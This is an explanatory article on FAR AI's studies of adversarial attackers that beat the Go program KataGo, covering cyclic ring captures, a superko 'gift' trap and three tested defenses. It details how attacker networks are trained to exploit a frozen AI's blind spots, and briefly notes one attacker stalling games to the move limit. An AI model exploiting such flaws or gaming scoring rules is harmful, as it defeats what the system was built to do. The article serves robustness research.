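# "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?": FAR AI's tests of three defenses for KataGo

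## How KataGo plays and how it was first beaten, 2022–2023

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street released it in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, much stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game but played so badly that a novice could defeat it. Several of the same researchers, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR AI, later studied whether the weakness could be repaired. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that they tested three defenses and found a new opponent that beat each of them.

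### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

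A group becomes permanently safe, or alive, once it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains, filling the first would be a self-capture, so the opponent can never begin. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it can connect to a living group or capture some of the stones around it, and this exception decides the games described below.

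The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a few points to compensate for moving second (6.5 in most of the matches reported here).

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the procedure to a human player's mixture of intuition and simulation. A neural network supplies the intuition. Given a board position, it estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move, with higher probabilities for moves that look promising.

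The simulation is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current board and works down the tree, taking at every step the move with the highest score, until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. The search adds that position, and the network evaluates it. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, the score of a candidate move c is

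V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(visits to all candidates) ÷ (1 + visits to c)

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beyond c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. The first term favors moves with good evaluations so far. The second favors moves with a high network probability but few visits, and it shrinks as visits to c accumulate. When the search ends, KataGo chooses its move mainly by visit count.

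Search can therefore correct only some of the network's mistakes. At the edge of the tree, KataGo relies entirely on the network's estimate, so if the network misjudges some kind of position, the search will repeat the error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

KataGo learned by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favor and who will win. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have since continued the training on their computers.

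KataGo's playing strength depends on how many positions its search examines before a move, counted in visits. Go players measure strength in Elo points, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins; a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked, from June 2022, would rate about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. Tseng and colleagues later found that KataGo's December 2023 network, at 64 visits, was 1,213 points stronger, which puts it at 3,951. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877, so the late-2023 network counts as superhuman at 64 visits. That is a small amount of search, since KataGo uses well over a thousand visits for the moves it learns from in its training games.

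These ratings are extrapolated from the results of an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The extrapolation uses matches between programs and relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. That assumption is reasonable for opponents who are trying to play good Go, but it fails for the opponent that Wang and colleagues built.

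### Training the attacker

The researchers froze one copy of KataGo, the victim, so that it could not learn during the experiment. They then trained a separate network, the attacker (which they call the "adversary"), solely to beat that copy. The attacker could place stones and pass like any other player. It was far smaller than the victim, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40, and it started from random settings. The random start encouraged the search for odd weaknesses, whereas a copy of a good player might only have become a slightly better one.

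The researchers trained the attacker largely the way KataGo was trained, but had it play the frozen victim instead of itself. They used only the attacker's moves as training examples. Including the victim's moves would have partly taught the attacker to imitate the program it was supposed to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also changed the attacker's search. An ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the program. The attacker's search instead samples the victim's replies from the victim's own network, so it anticipates KataGo's mistakes rather than assuming good moves. These predictions are imperfect because they leave out any corrections the victim's own search would make. A variant that reran the victim's search at every simulated turn predicted the replies better, but it multiplied the computation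 by the victim's number of visits, and they kept it for side experiments.

A random network loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little from them, so the attacker first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search. Each time the attacker won more than half of its games, it faced a later version. Once it could beat the 2022 network, the researchers raised that network's visits in steps, up to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before most of the increases.

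The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game while those stray stones still kept the area from counting as KataGo's territory under the computer rules in use. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip). It stopped working once KataGo searched even 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, which produced a more serious attacker that wins by capturing a ring of stones. Later defenses were aimed at its strongest version, called the original attacker.

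### One cyclic capture

A Go expert on the team went through one of these games move by move. KataGo, the victim, played Black with 1,600 visits. White, the attacker, opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began a small, square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere, White stayed near the edges and left the center to Black.

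From move 74, White began to use the dead-looking stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it loosely surrounded Black's position in that quarter, while Black's stones formed a ring around the white group inside. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Black played elsewhere, and the game went on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovery.

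In most games of this type, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Wu has suggested that programs like KataGo misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in ordinary play.

A human player would capture the stones in the middle. They have few liberties and cannot gain more, so Black can capture them well before White finishes the encirclement. The capture leaves empty points inside the ring, so the ring is no longer short of liberties. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs succeed at this defense virtually 100% of the time.

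### How well the attack worked

Searching only 600 positions per move, the original attacker achieved the following results against the 2022 network, here without the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from few games, and the true rate at 10 million visits could be from the high fifties to the low eighties in percent, though even the low end would be remarkable. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so that much search is impractical as a routine defense.

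More search helps KataGo in individual positions. Wang and colleagues collected ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to win. It had chosen a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. However, the attacker had also trained against heavier search, and its traps had become deeper. When an earlier version of the attacker played KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. When the final version played KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. In five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, KataGo did not find a saving move even with a billion visits.

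Training the original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the victim took at least 15,881, and reported that the attacker had used 14% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate for the victim to 21,681 GPU-days, because the later stages of KataGo's training had used more search for each example than Wang and colleagues had allowed for. With the new estimate, the attacker used about 10% as much compute as the victim.

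Other Go AIs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, and with its search still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players would struggle to win one game in a hundred against either program.

People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help during play. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a customized KataGo, the strongest program then available on the online server KGS. According to the project's page *Human games*, the capture also succeeded in the remaining game, but the program still had enough points to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones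 at the start, an advantage that would almost never leave a professional losing. Other players have since used the cyclic attack on the programs Sai and FineArt.

Tony Wang, another of the researchers and a novice at Go, played the original attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker was at some disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies, not a human beginner's, but the margins leave little doubt that it is a poor player. Its 97% win rate against KataGo must therefore come from exploiting a particular flaw. If it had simply become better at Go than KataGo, the result would have shown that KataGo's training was inefficient.

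### The question of 2024 and its yardsticks

Nobody had designed KataGo to withstand opponents of this kind, so the result left open whether a deliberate effort could protect it. Tseng and colleagues took up that question. They regarded Go as a favorable case because the program is far better than people at the game, an attacker can only make legal moves, and Go is already a contest between opponents, so resisting an attack should not conflict with playing well. They also had a specific attack to defend against first, one that a person can explain to a beginner in a few minutes.

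They kept the earlier assumptions about access. The attacker may submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can. It is not allowed to see the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, or use them to calculate which inputs would mislead the network.

The paper offers three definitions of robustness for a Go program. Under the first, human robustness, the program must never make a game-losing blunder that a person would have avoided. The formal version imagines an all-knowing observer who may hand some of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill, because a human could hardly be expected to know in advance when a superhuman program is about to go wrong. The program fails if that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The result must be intentional to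 rule out luck, since some beginners capture doomed stones for no good reason and happen to protect themselves by doing so. KataGo failed this test in 2022 because almost any amateur would have captured the stones inside the ring.

Training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins at least a chosen share of its games while using no more computing per move than the victim. Dividing this amount by the computing used to train the victim gives a fraction that can be compared between programs. For the 2022 network and a required win rate of 97%, the original attacker gives a fraction of 2,223 ÷ 21,681, or about 0.10.

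The figure is only an upper limit, because there may be an attacker that needs less compute, which nobody has looked for. An earlier version of the same attacker, after 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% of its games against the victim with the passing rule, which puts the fraction for that slightly lower win rate below 0.06. The figure also depends on what access the attacker is assumed to have. A copy of the victim wins half of its games against the original, so an attacker with the weights could win 50% of its games without any training.

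The last definition, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is inference-compute robustness, meaning how quickly the victim's results against an attacker improve as the victim searches more. They compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Wang and colleagues estimated that searching fifty times as much was worth about 834 Elo points to an older KataGo network, enough to win about 99 games in 100 against the copy. Against the original attacker, KataGo's share of wins rose from 3% to 28% when its search increased about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits.

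## Training KataGo against the attacks, December 2022 to mid-2024

In December 2022, before Tseng and colleagues began their tests, Wu started adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues measured how well this defense worked, then built a more intensive version in which they alternately trained a victim and an attacker.

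### KataGo's own patch

In a comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that a large ring whose survival is in doubt appears naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for KataGo to learn much about it from self-play. With the patch, some self-play games therefore started with such a ring already on the board. KataGo played both sides from there, and the network learned from the result whether the ring had been safe.

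At first, 0.08% of self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the original attacker's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring and Wu added them. After two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically for many of these positions, but Wu wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the improvement was in positions shortly before the capture. Wu expected the learning to spread to positions earlier in the game over successive networks, and thought KataGo was "probably still quite exploitable" in the meantime.

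The network of May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker even without search, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*. But the original attacker was fixed, meaning it did not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains against the defended system, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original attacker, continuing its training against the May 2023 network. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. It still captured a ring, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

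Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the network of December 2023, which had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training. They fine-tuned the retrained attacker for another 1,098 GPU-days against successive KataGo releases and called the result the "continuous" attacker. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It still won 27% at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that this network needs to outplay every human. It built the same shape inside the ring in almost every game, whereas the original attacker's shapes had varied more. The researchers suspect that adversarial training had left KataGo with fewer positions that it misjudged, which would be a real gain, so the attacker had to aim for a particular one.

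### The gift attack

The researchers also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They trained another attacker, starting from an early copy of the original that could beat the 2022 network without search but had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. For a while, this attacker prolonged many training games to the 900-move limit, where it might win on an unfinished position. The researchers counted such games as losses, then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped.

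The finished "gift" attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Training it, including the early copy, took 1,865 GPU-days, or 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has a single stone inside one of the attacker's groups, which is about to die. KataGo adds a second stone next to it, although this gains nothing, and the attacker captures both with one stone. Recapturing that stone immediately would restore the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so the superko rule forbids it. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker uses its next move to complete a second eye, which saves the group.

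The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It began offering pairs of stones at move 206, at first harmlessly. The attacker formed an eye at the top of the board at move 263, and KataGo's gift at move 344 revived the whole group there. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

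This blunder is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives information about which moves those rules forbid. Wu reported his findings in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the study. When Wu changed the superko rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. Similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games where the rule makes no difference, so Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat them as harmless everywhere.

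More search quickly exposes the error because the damage comes within two or three moves, sooner than in most cyclic attacks. The gift attacker's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits.

The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. But the weakness was not new, because Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions the attacker produced. The attacker had probably learned to set up the trap against one particular opponent.

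### After the second patch

The researchers disclosed both attacks to Wu, who added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May 2024, the continuous attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, over 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the May 2023 attacker against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They named it the "big" attacker, after its larger, more oblong ring. They stopped training while its results were still improving, because games against a victim that searched so much had come to need a lot of compute.

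Including its predecessors' training, the big attacker took 9% as much compute to train as the May 2024 network. Anyone who already had the May 2023 attacker would have needed only the last 293 GPU-days, or 0.7%.

The big attacker had never trained against the December 2023 network, but it also won 35% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits, compared with the continuous attacker's 27%. So the weakness it used was probably present before February 2024, and the added positions had not removed it, although they had protected KataGo against two other attackers.

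In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger networks, which the researchers did not test. KataGo's training site lists even stronger networks from March and April 2026.

### Beating the patched program by hand

Pelrine tried to copy the new attacks by hand, as with the original attack. All three attempts were against the December 2023 network, so their difficulty can be compared.

The big attack was the easiest to use against a strong setting. Pelrine won with it on the third try against KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the continuous attack took more than 20 tries at 512 visits. In the game where the continuous attack succeeded, Pelrine's final threat to the ring also threatened to cut off and capture the ring's tail, which would have made the move valuable anyway. KataGo gave up the tail, then played elsewhere again and lost the ring. Pelrine suspects that the move's ordinary purpose made KataGo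 less likely to search the continuations that endangered the ring. KataGo also chose the losing move in that position at 4,096 visits, so the combined threat might work against heavier search.

Pelrine succeeded with the gift attack only against KataGo without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the stones, even though the necessary shapes were easy to build. For the attack to work, KataGo has to rate the gift above moves elsewhere without searching that part of the board deeply enough to find what follows. The more KataGo searches, the harder it is for a person to arrange both conditions.

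The patched program therefore still lacked human-level robustness, and not only in positions with rings, because an ordinary player would not have offered the two stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Each patch had dealt with known attacks but left KataGo open to the next one. Tseng and colleagues therefore used iterated adversarial training to try to work through many attacks in advance. They began with the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The ninth round produced the final victim, v9, and the final attacker, a9, which no victim had trained against.

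This defense used far more adversarial games than Wu's patch. The victim played 18% of its games against the attacker. It played the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the attacker supplied half as many examples as a self-play game, and about 10% of its examples came from games against the attacker. In preliminary runs, a share of 20% or more had often weakened the victim's ordinary play, while 5% or less had slowed the defense. Learning from full games is less efficient than starting from chosen positions, but it does not require an expert to choose the positions.

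At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, though it rarely reached 100%. It also beat the earlier attackers, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. The victims remained vulnerable throughout when they used very little search.

Against v9, however, a9 won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, even though it had trained only against v9 at up to 512 visits. a9 places a small diamond of four stones and lets v9 form a ring around it. Earlier attackers had built a very large group inside the ring, or one that involved repeated captures of single stones. A human player would see these as versions of one attack with the same remedy. The victims had learned to deal with each version they met but had not learned the general remedy.

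Wu suggested a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The ring can be large or small and may or may not have an eye, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. These and other differences produce a vast number of combinations. An attacker that has found one weakness gains little from finding others, so each attacker probably reveals only one or two.

The nine rounds were also uneven. Attackers a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against the victims they had trained against. Those victims were probably no safer than v9, since a9 beat all of them even at 4,096 visits. The attackers had more likely become stuck refining a mediocre attack, and the researchers cut some runs short to save compute, so the next victims had weaker opponents to learn from. Better attackers might have produced a stronger defense. The experiment is therefore a less thorough test of the method than the number of rounds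 suggests.

### Fresh attackers against the final victim

The attacker a9 was descended from attackers that had trained against all of v9's predecessors. An outsider attacking v9 would lack this advantage, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that had never played those predecessors.

The "atari" attacker started from the early copy that had not discovered rings, but it still found a cyclic attack. It leads v9 to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The connection is normally secure because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the player can take the other. After surrounding the ring, the attacker threatens to split a joint. When v9 connects the joint, it fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the attacker captures everything on the next move. v9 could have saved the ring by capturing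 some of the many attacking stones that were in atari. The atari attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of v9's total.

The "stall" attacker was the original attacker with another 211 GPU-days of training. It passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring similar to the original attacker's. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* gives no firm explanation for the passing. When the attacker passes as Black, v9 could win at once by passing too, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the attacker, though the researchers expect that training with the changed setting would have produced a different attack. The stall attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

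These attackers and the gift attacker searched 600 positions per move, slightly more than their victims' 512. To test whether they won only because they searched more, Tseng and colleagues kept the victims at 512 and reduced the attackers' search. Without any search, the three attackers still won between 13% and 29% of their games. At 64 positions per move they won between 55% and 91%, and the stall attacker did as well as it had at 600. Extra search therefore helps them but cannot account for most of their success. It also cannot explain the results of the continuous attacker, the big attacker or a9, which won many games against victims that searched over a hundred times as many positions.

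The nine rounds provided some protection. At 4,096 visits, the two new attackers won about 5% of their games, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended 2022 network. With fewer visits, the benefit is hard to see. The atari attacker was winning over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the 2022 network.

Even at 4,096 visits, v9 may be less well protected than it seems. The results of a9 show that v9 still has weaknesses at that level, and the fresh attackers may have missed them. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, but they might have improved again with more. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

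### What the defense cost

The nine rounds slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, v9 is 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network, which wins 66% of the games between them. Even so, v9's estimated rating of 5,017 is more than 1,100 points above the highest any human has reached.

Training a9 took 7,337 GPU-days in total, or 26% of the 28,296 for v9. But within the nine rounds alone, training the attackers took about 18 times as much compute as training the victims.

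| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

The two comparisons differ because they count different things. The total for v9 includes 21,681 GPU-days of ordinary KataGo training up to June 2022. It also includes the compute used to train the original attacker and all the attackers up to a8, because v9 could not have learned its defense without them. The total for a9 includes those same attackers. The table leaves out everything before the first round and separates defense training from attack training. Once the researchers had an attack, they could train KataGo to resist it in days or weeks of GPU time, but finding the next attack usually took hundreds of GPU-days.

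The compute used to train the attackers did not rise steadily from round to round, so it isn't clear evidence that successful attacks were becoming harder to find. It also depended on how the researchers chose to train and when they chose to stop. In round 4, for example, they used about 420 GPU-days to train against an intermediate version of the victim, a step they later thought they could have skipped.

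## Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer

Both kinds of adversarial training changed only the games KataGo's network learned from. Tseng and colleagues' third defense changed the network's design, which Wu suspected of causing the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional. Each convolutional layer updates the network's description of a point using only that point and its immediate neighbors, so information travels one point per layer and needs many layers to cross the board. A few other layers summarize the whole board, but their summaries carry little information about which stones are connected.

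In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compared this process to a game of telephone and described how such a network might count liberties. Suppose it has counted three liberties along the part of a group to the east of some stone, and the stone has one of its own. The next layer can then pass a total of four to the stone's western neighbor. This works if the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a ring, the count can pass around it and include the same liberties two or three times, so the network judges a ring that is about to die to be safe. The network could avoid this error by tracking which liberties it had already counted, but that would use more of its capacity for little gain, because large rings in danger are very rare in self-play. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape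 and they come up constantly in self-play.

Wu had tested part of this account by editing positions. Breaking the ring while leaving the group inside it surrounded removed the misjudgment in many positions. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside made no difference. The edits are good evidence that the ring itself is the problem, though they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the shortage of examples together were the main reason, and had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

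Wu also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudge rings. These programs all use convolutional networks and all learned by self-play, so either feature could explain the shared weakness. Testing a program that learned by self-play without a convolutional network would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A transformer that learned by self-play

Tseng and colleagues built such a program with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It divides the board, padded from 19 by 19 points to 20 by 20, into 100 squares of two by two points. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much each square should draw on every other square, however far apart they are. Information can therefore pass between opposite sides of a ring in a single layer. Another reason to try the design was that several image-recognition studies had found transformers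 modestly more resistant to misleading images than convolutional networks, although others disputed this.

The researchers kept KataGo's input and output layers and replaced the rest of the network with a transformer. Earlier transformers for Go had learned from the games of humans or convolutional programs, and might have picked up their mistakes. This one learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves. The researchers started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and finally 16 layers, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began playing its own. Training took 1,247 GPU-days because of an inefficient setting. The researchers estimate that it would have taken 563 without that mistake, less than 3% of the compute used for the 2022 KataGo network.

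The resulting program needs a lot of search to play well. Its estimated rating is 3,863 Elo at 32,768 visits, 14 points below the highest rating any human had reached, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. KataGo's December 2023 network reached a similar level with 64 visits.

The researchers also tested the transformer against people on the online Go server KGS. It used 65,536 visits per move, with the search split into 64 parallel threads to make it faster. The split also made it slightly weaker, with an estimated rating of 3,848. Over 1,000 ranked games, mostly against humans who received a handicap, it rose as high as ninth place. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so the researchers also paid two of them to play it. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

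Li won the first game with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult sequence of opening moves in a corner. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it until positions from the sequence were added to its training by hand. The transformer's training did not include those positions. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the second game and lost. The professional games support the estimate that the transformer plays at a strong professional level, but with at least one serious gap in its opening play.

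### How the attacks fared

The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is similar to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The attacker loses to beginners, so it could hardly have won any of these games through good play. Even this low win rate therefore suggests that the transformer shares the weakness.

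Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original attacker against the transformer, raising the transformer's search in steps from 1 visit to 2,048. The new attacker won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, 32 times the most search it had faced in training. It crowds the board with stones and builds the ring nearer the center than the original attacker did, usually around a small group.

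Without computer help during the game, Pelrine also beat the version that had played on KGS, and found this easier than any of the attacks on the patched KataGo. Pelrine gave the groups surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so the transformer could not save the ring at the last moment by capturing one of them. It would have had to detect the danger early.

Training the new attacker, including the original attacker it was fine-tuned from, took 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times as much as the transformer's short training. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days (also adjusted for the inefficient setting), about 73% of the transformer's total. The experiment shows that the transformer lacks human-level robustness, but not that an outsider starting from nothing could beat a transformer with little compute.

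### Was the network too shallow?

Attention lets distant parts of the board exchange information, but the network still has to identify which stones form a connected group. Sixteen layers might be too few to do this for a large ring. If so, the transformer should handle rings better on smaller boards, where they are shorter.

The new attacker still won many games against the transformer at 512 visits on a 13-by-13 board. The original attacker could beat the 2022 KataGo network on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, so the transformer had no clear advantage on small boards.

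The researchers also constructed a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The transformer could therefore evaluate almost the same position accurately when it contained no ring, much as convolutional networks could in Wu's edited positions. More search helped here too, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

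Given these results, a few extra layers are unlikely to solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design could solve it.

### Vulnerability during training

The transformer's results might reflect how the researchers trained it rather than its design, since they had far less compute than KataGo and used a simpler setup. As a control, they trained a small convolutional network, with 10 blocks of layers, under the same settings. After 121 GPU-days, it was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many adjustable numbers. Under these conditions, the transformer was the less efficient design for Go.

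The control network was also highly vulnerable to the attacker trained against the transformer, so the attacker was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. Vulnerability dropped each time the researchers moved to a larger transformer, because the new network started from random settings. It soon rose again as the network learned from the earlier games.

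Among versions from different stages of training, the stronger ones generally lost more often to the original attacker. Perhaps a network has to learn that large connected groups are usually safe before it can overestimate the safety of a ring, although nobody has tested this. The comparison is also biased, because the attackers had trained against strong programs and may not have been able to get weak ones to form a ring. The early networks were therefore not necessarily safer from an attacker trained to beat them.

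The control network became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

### What else could cause the weakness

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, but their experiment shows only that the weakness can arise without it. KataGo and the transformer could make similar mistakes for different reasons. However, the original attacker trained only against convolutional networks and still won some games against the transformer, which makes a common cause more likely.

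The researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. In self-play, a program's opponent has the same blind spots it does. If both sides misjudge a ring of stones as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, and the game produces no example that would correct the error. The transformer's trouble with the Flying Dagger fits this explanation, because self-play had left a similar weakness in KataGo.

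The other possibility they mention is deep learning in general. A network may settle on a simple rule that works for nearly all of its examples, whoever played the games. Ju and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they designed it for another purpose, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They trained two networks on a million games between highly ranked human players on the online platform Tygem, with no self-play. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other, ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks.

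They then had both networks play the original attacker from 24 openings taken from its games against KataGo. Each opening already contained a ring, and the networks played each one 30 times.

| Network | Games in which the attack succeeded | Error in judging who would own the points |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.44% | 2.58 |
| ResTNet | 23.91% | 1.07 |

The error is a mean squared error, and a completely confident wrong answer scores 4. The purely convolutional network had never played itself but still failed in most of the games, so self-play is probably not necessary for the weakness either. Human games also contain few large rings in danger, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both this network and KataGo. However, the network was much weaker than KataGo and may have lost some games through ordinary mistakes.

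ResTNet's better result suggests that the design of the network matters after all, since both networks learned from the same games. ResTNet mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer had no convolutional blocks in its main body. But Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against the original attacker, which had never trained against it. KataGo's patched networks also beat that attacker easily, but then lost to retrained attackers. Nobody has reported retraining an attacker against ResTNet, so its robustness to an adaptive attack is unknown.

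To separate the explanations, researchers could keep one network design and vary its opponents. If a network trained against many different opponents withstood newly trained cyclic attackers, while an equally strong one trained by self-play did not, self-play would be the likely cause. Researchers could also train a network on many kinds of ring and test it on others. Failure on the unseen kinds would suggest a problem with how the network generalizes, which more varied opponents might not fix. The nine rounds of adversarial training came close to such a test, and the victims did fail on new variants. But they had learned from only nine attackers, several of them mediocre, so they may have seen too few kinds of ring.

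Another approach is to examine the network's internal calculations to find out how it counts liberties. Haoxing Du had studied Leela Zero's network at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Du wrote that one group there had looked into a related problem but had not got very far. Du thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. Tseng and colleagues cite no study that did so, and Wu's account of double counting remains a hypothesis. Ju and colleagues mapped which points ResTNet's attention focused on in a game with a ring. In one map, it focused on white stones all over the board that survived to the end. This suggests that ResTNet can pick out living stones at a distance, but it does not explain how KataGo misjudges a ring.

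### KataGo networks after May 2024

KataGo released a transformer-based design in 2026, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games. AI Sensei switched its servers to the strongest of the new networks and found the analysis significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Transformers can therefore work very well for Go, and the poor efficiency of the 2024 version was not inherent to them.

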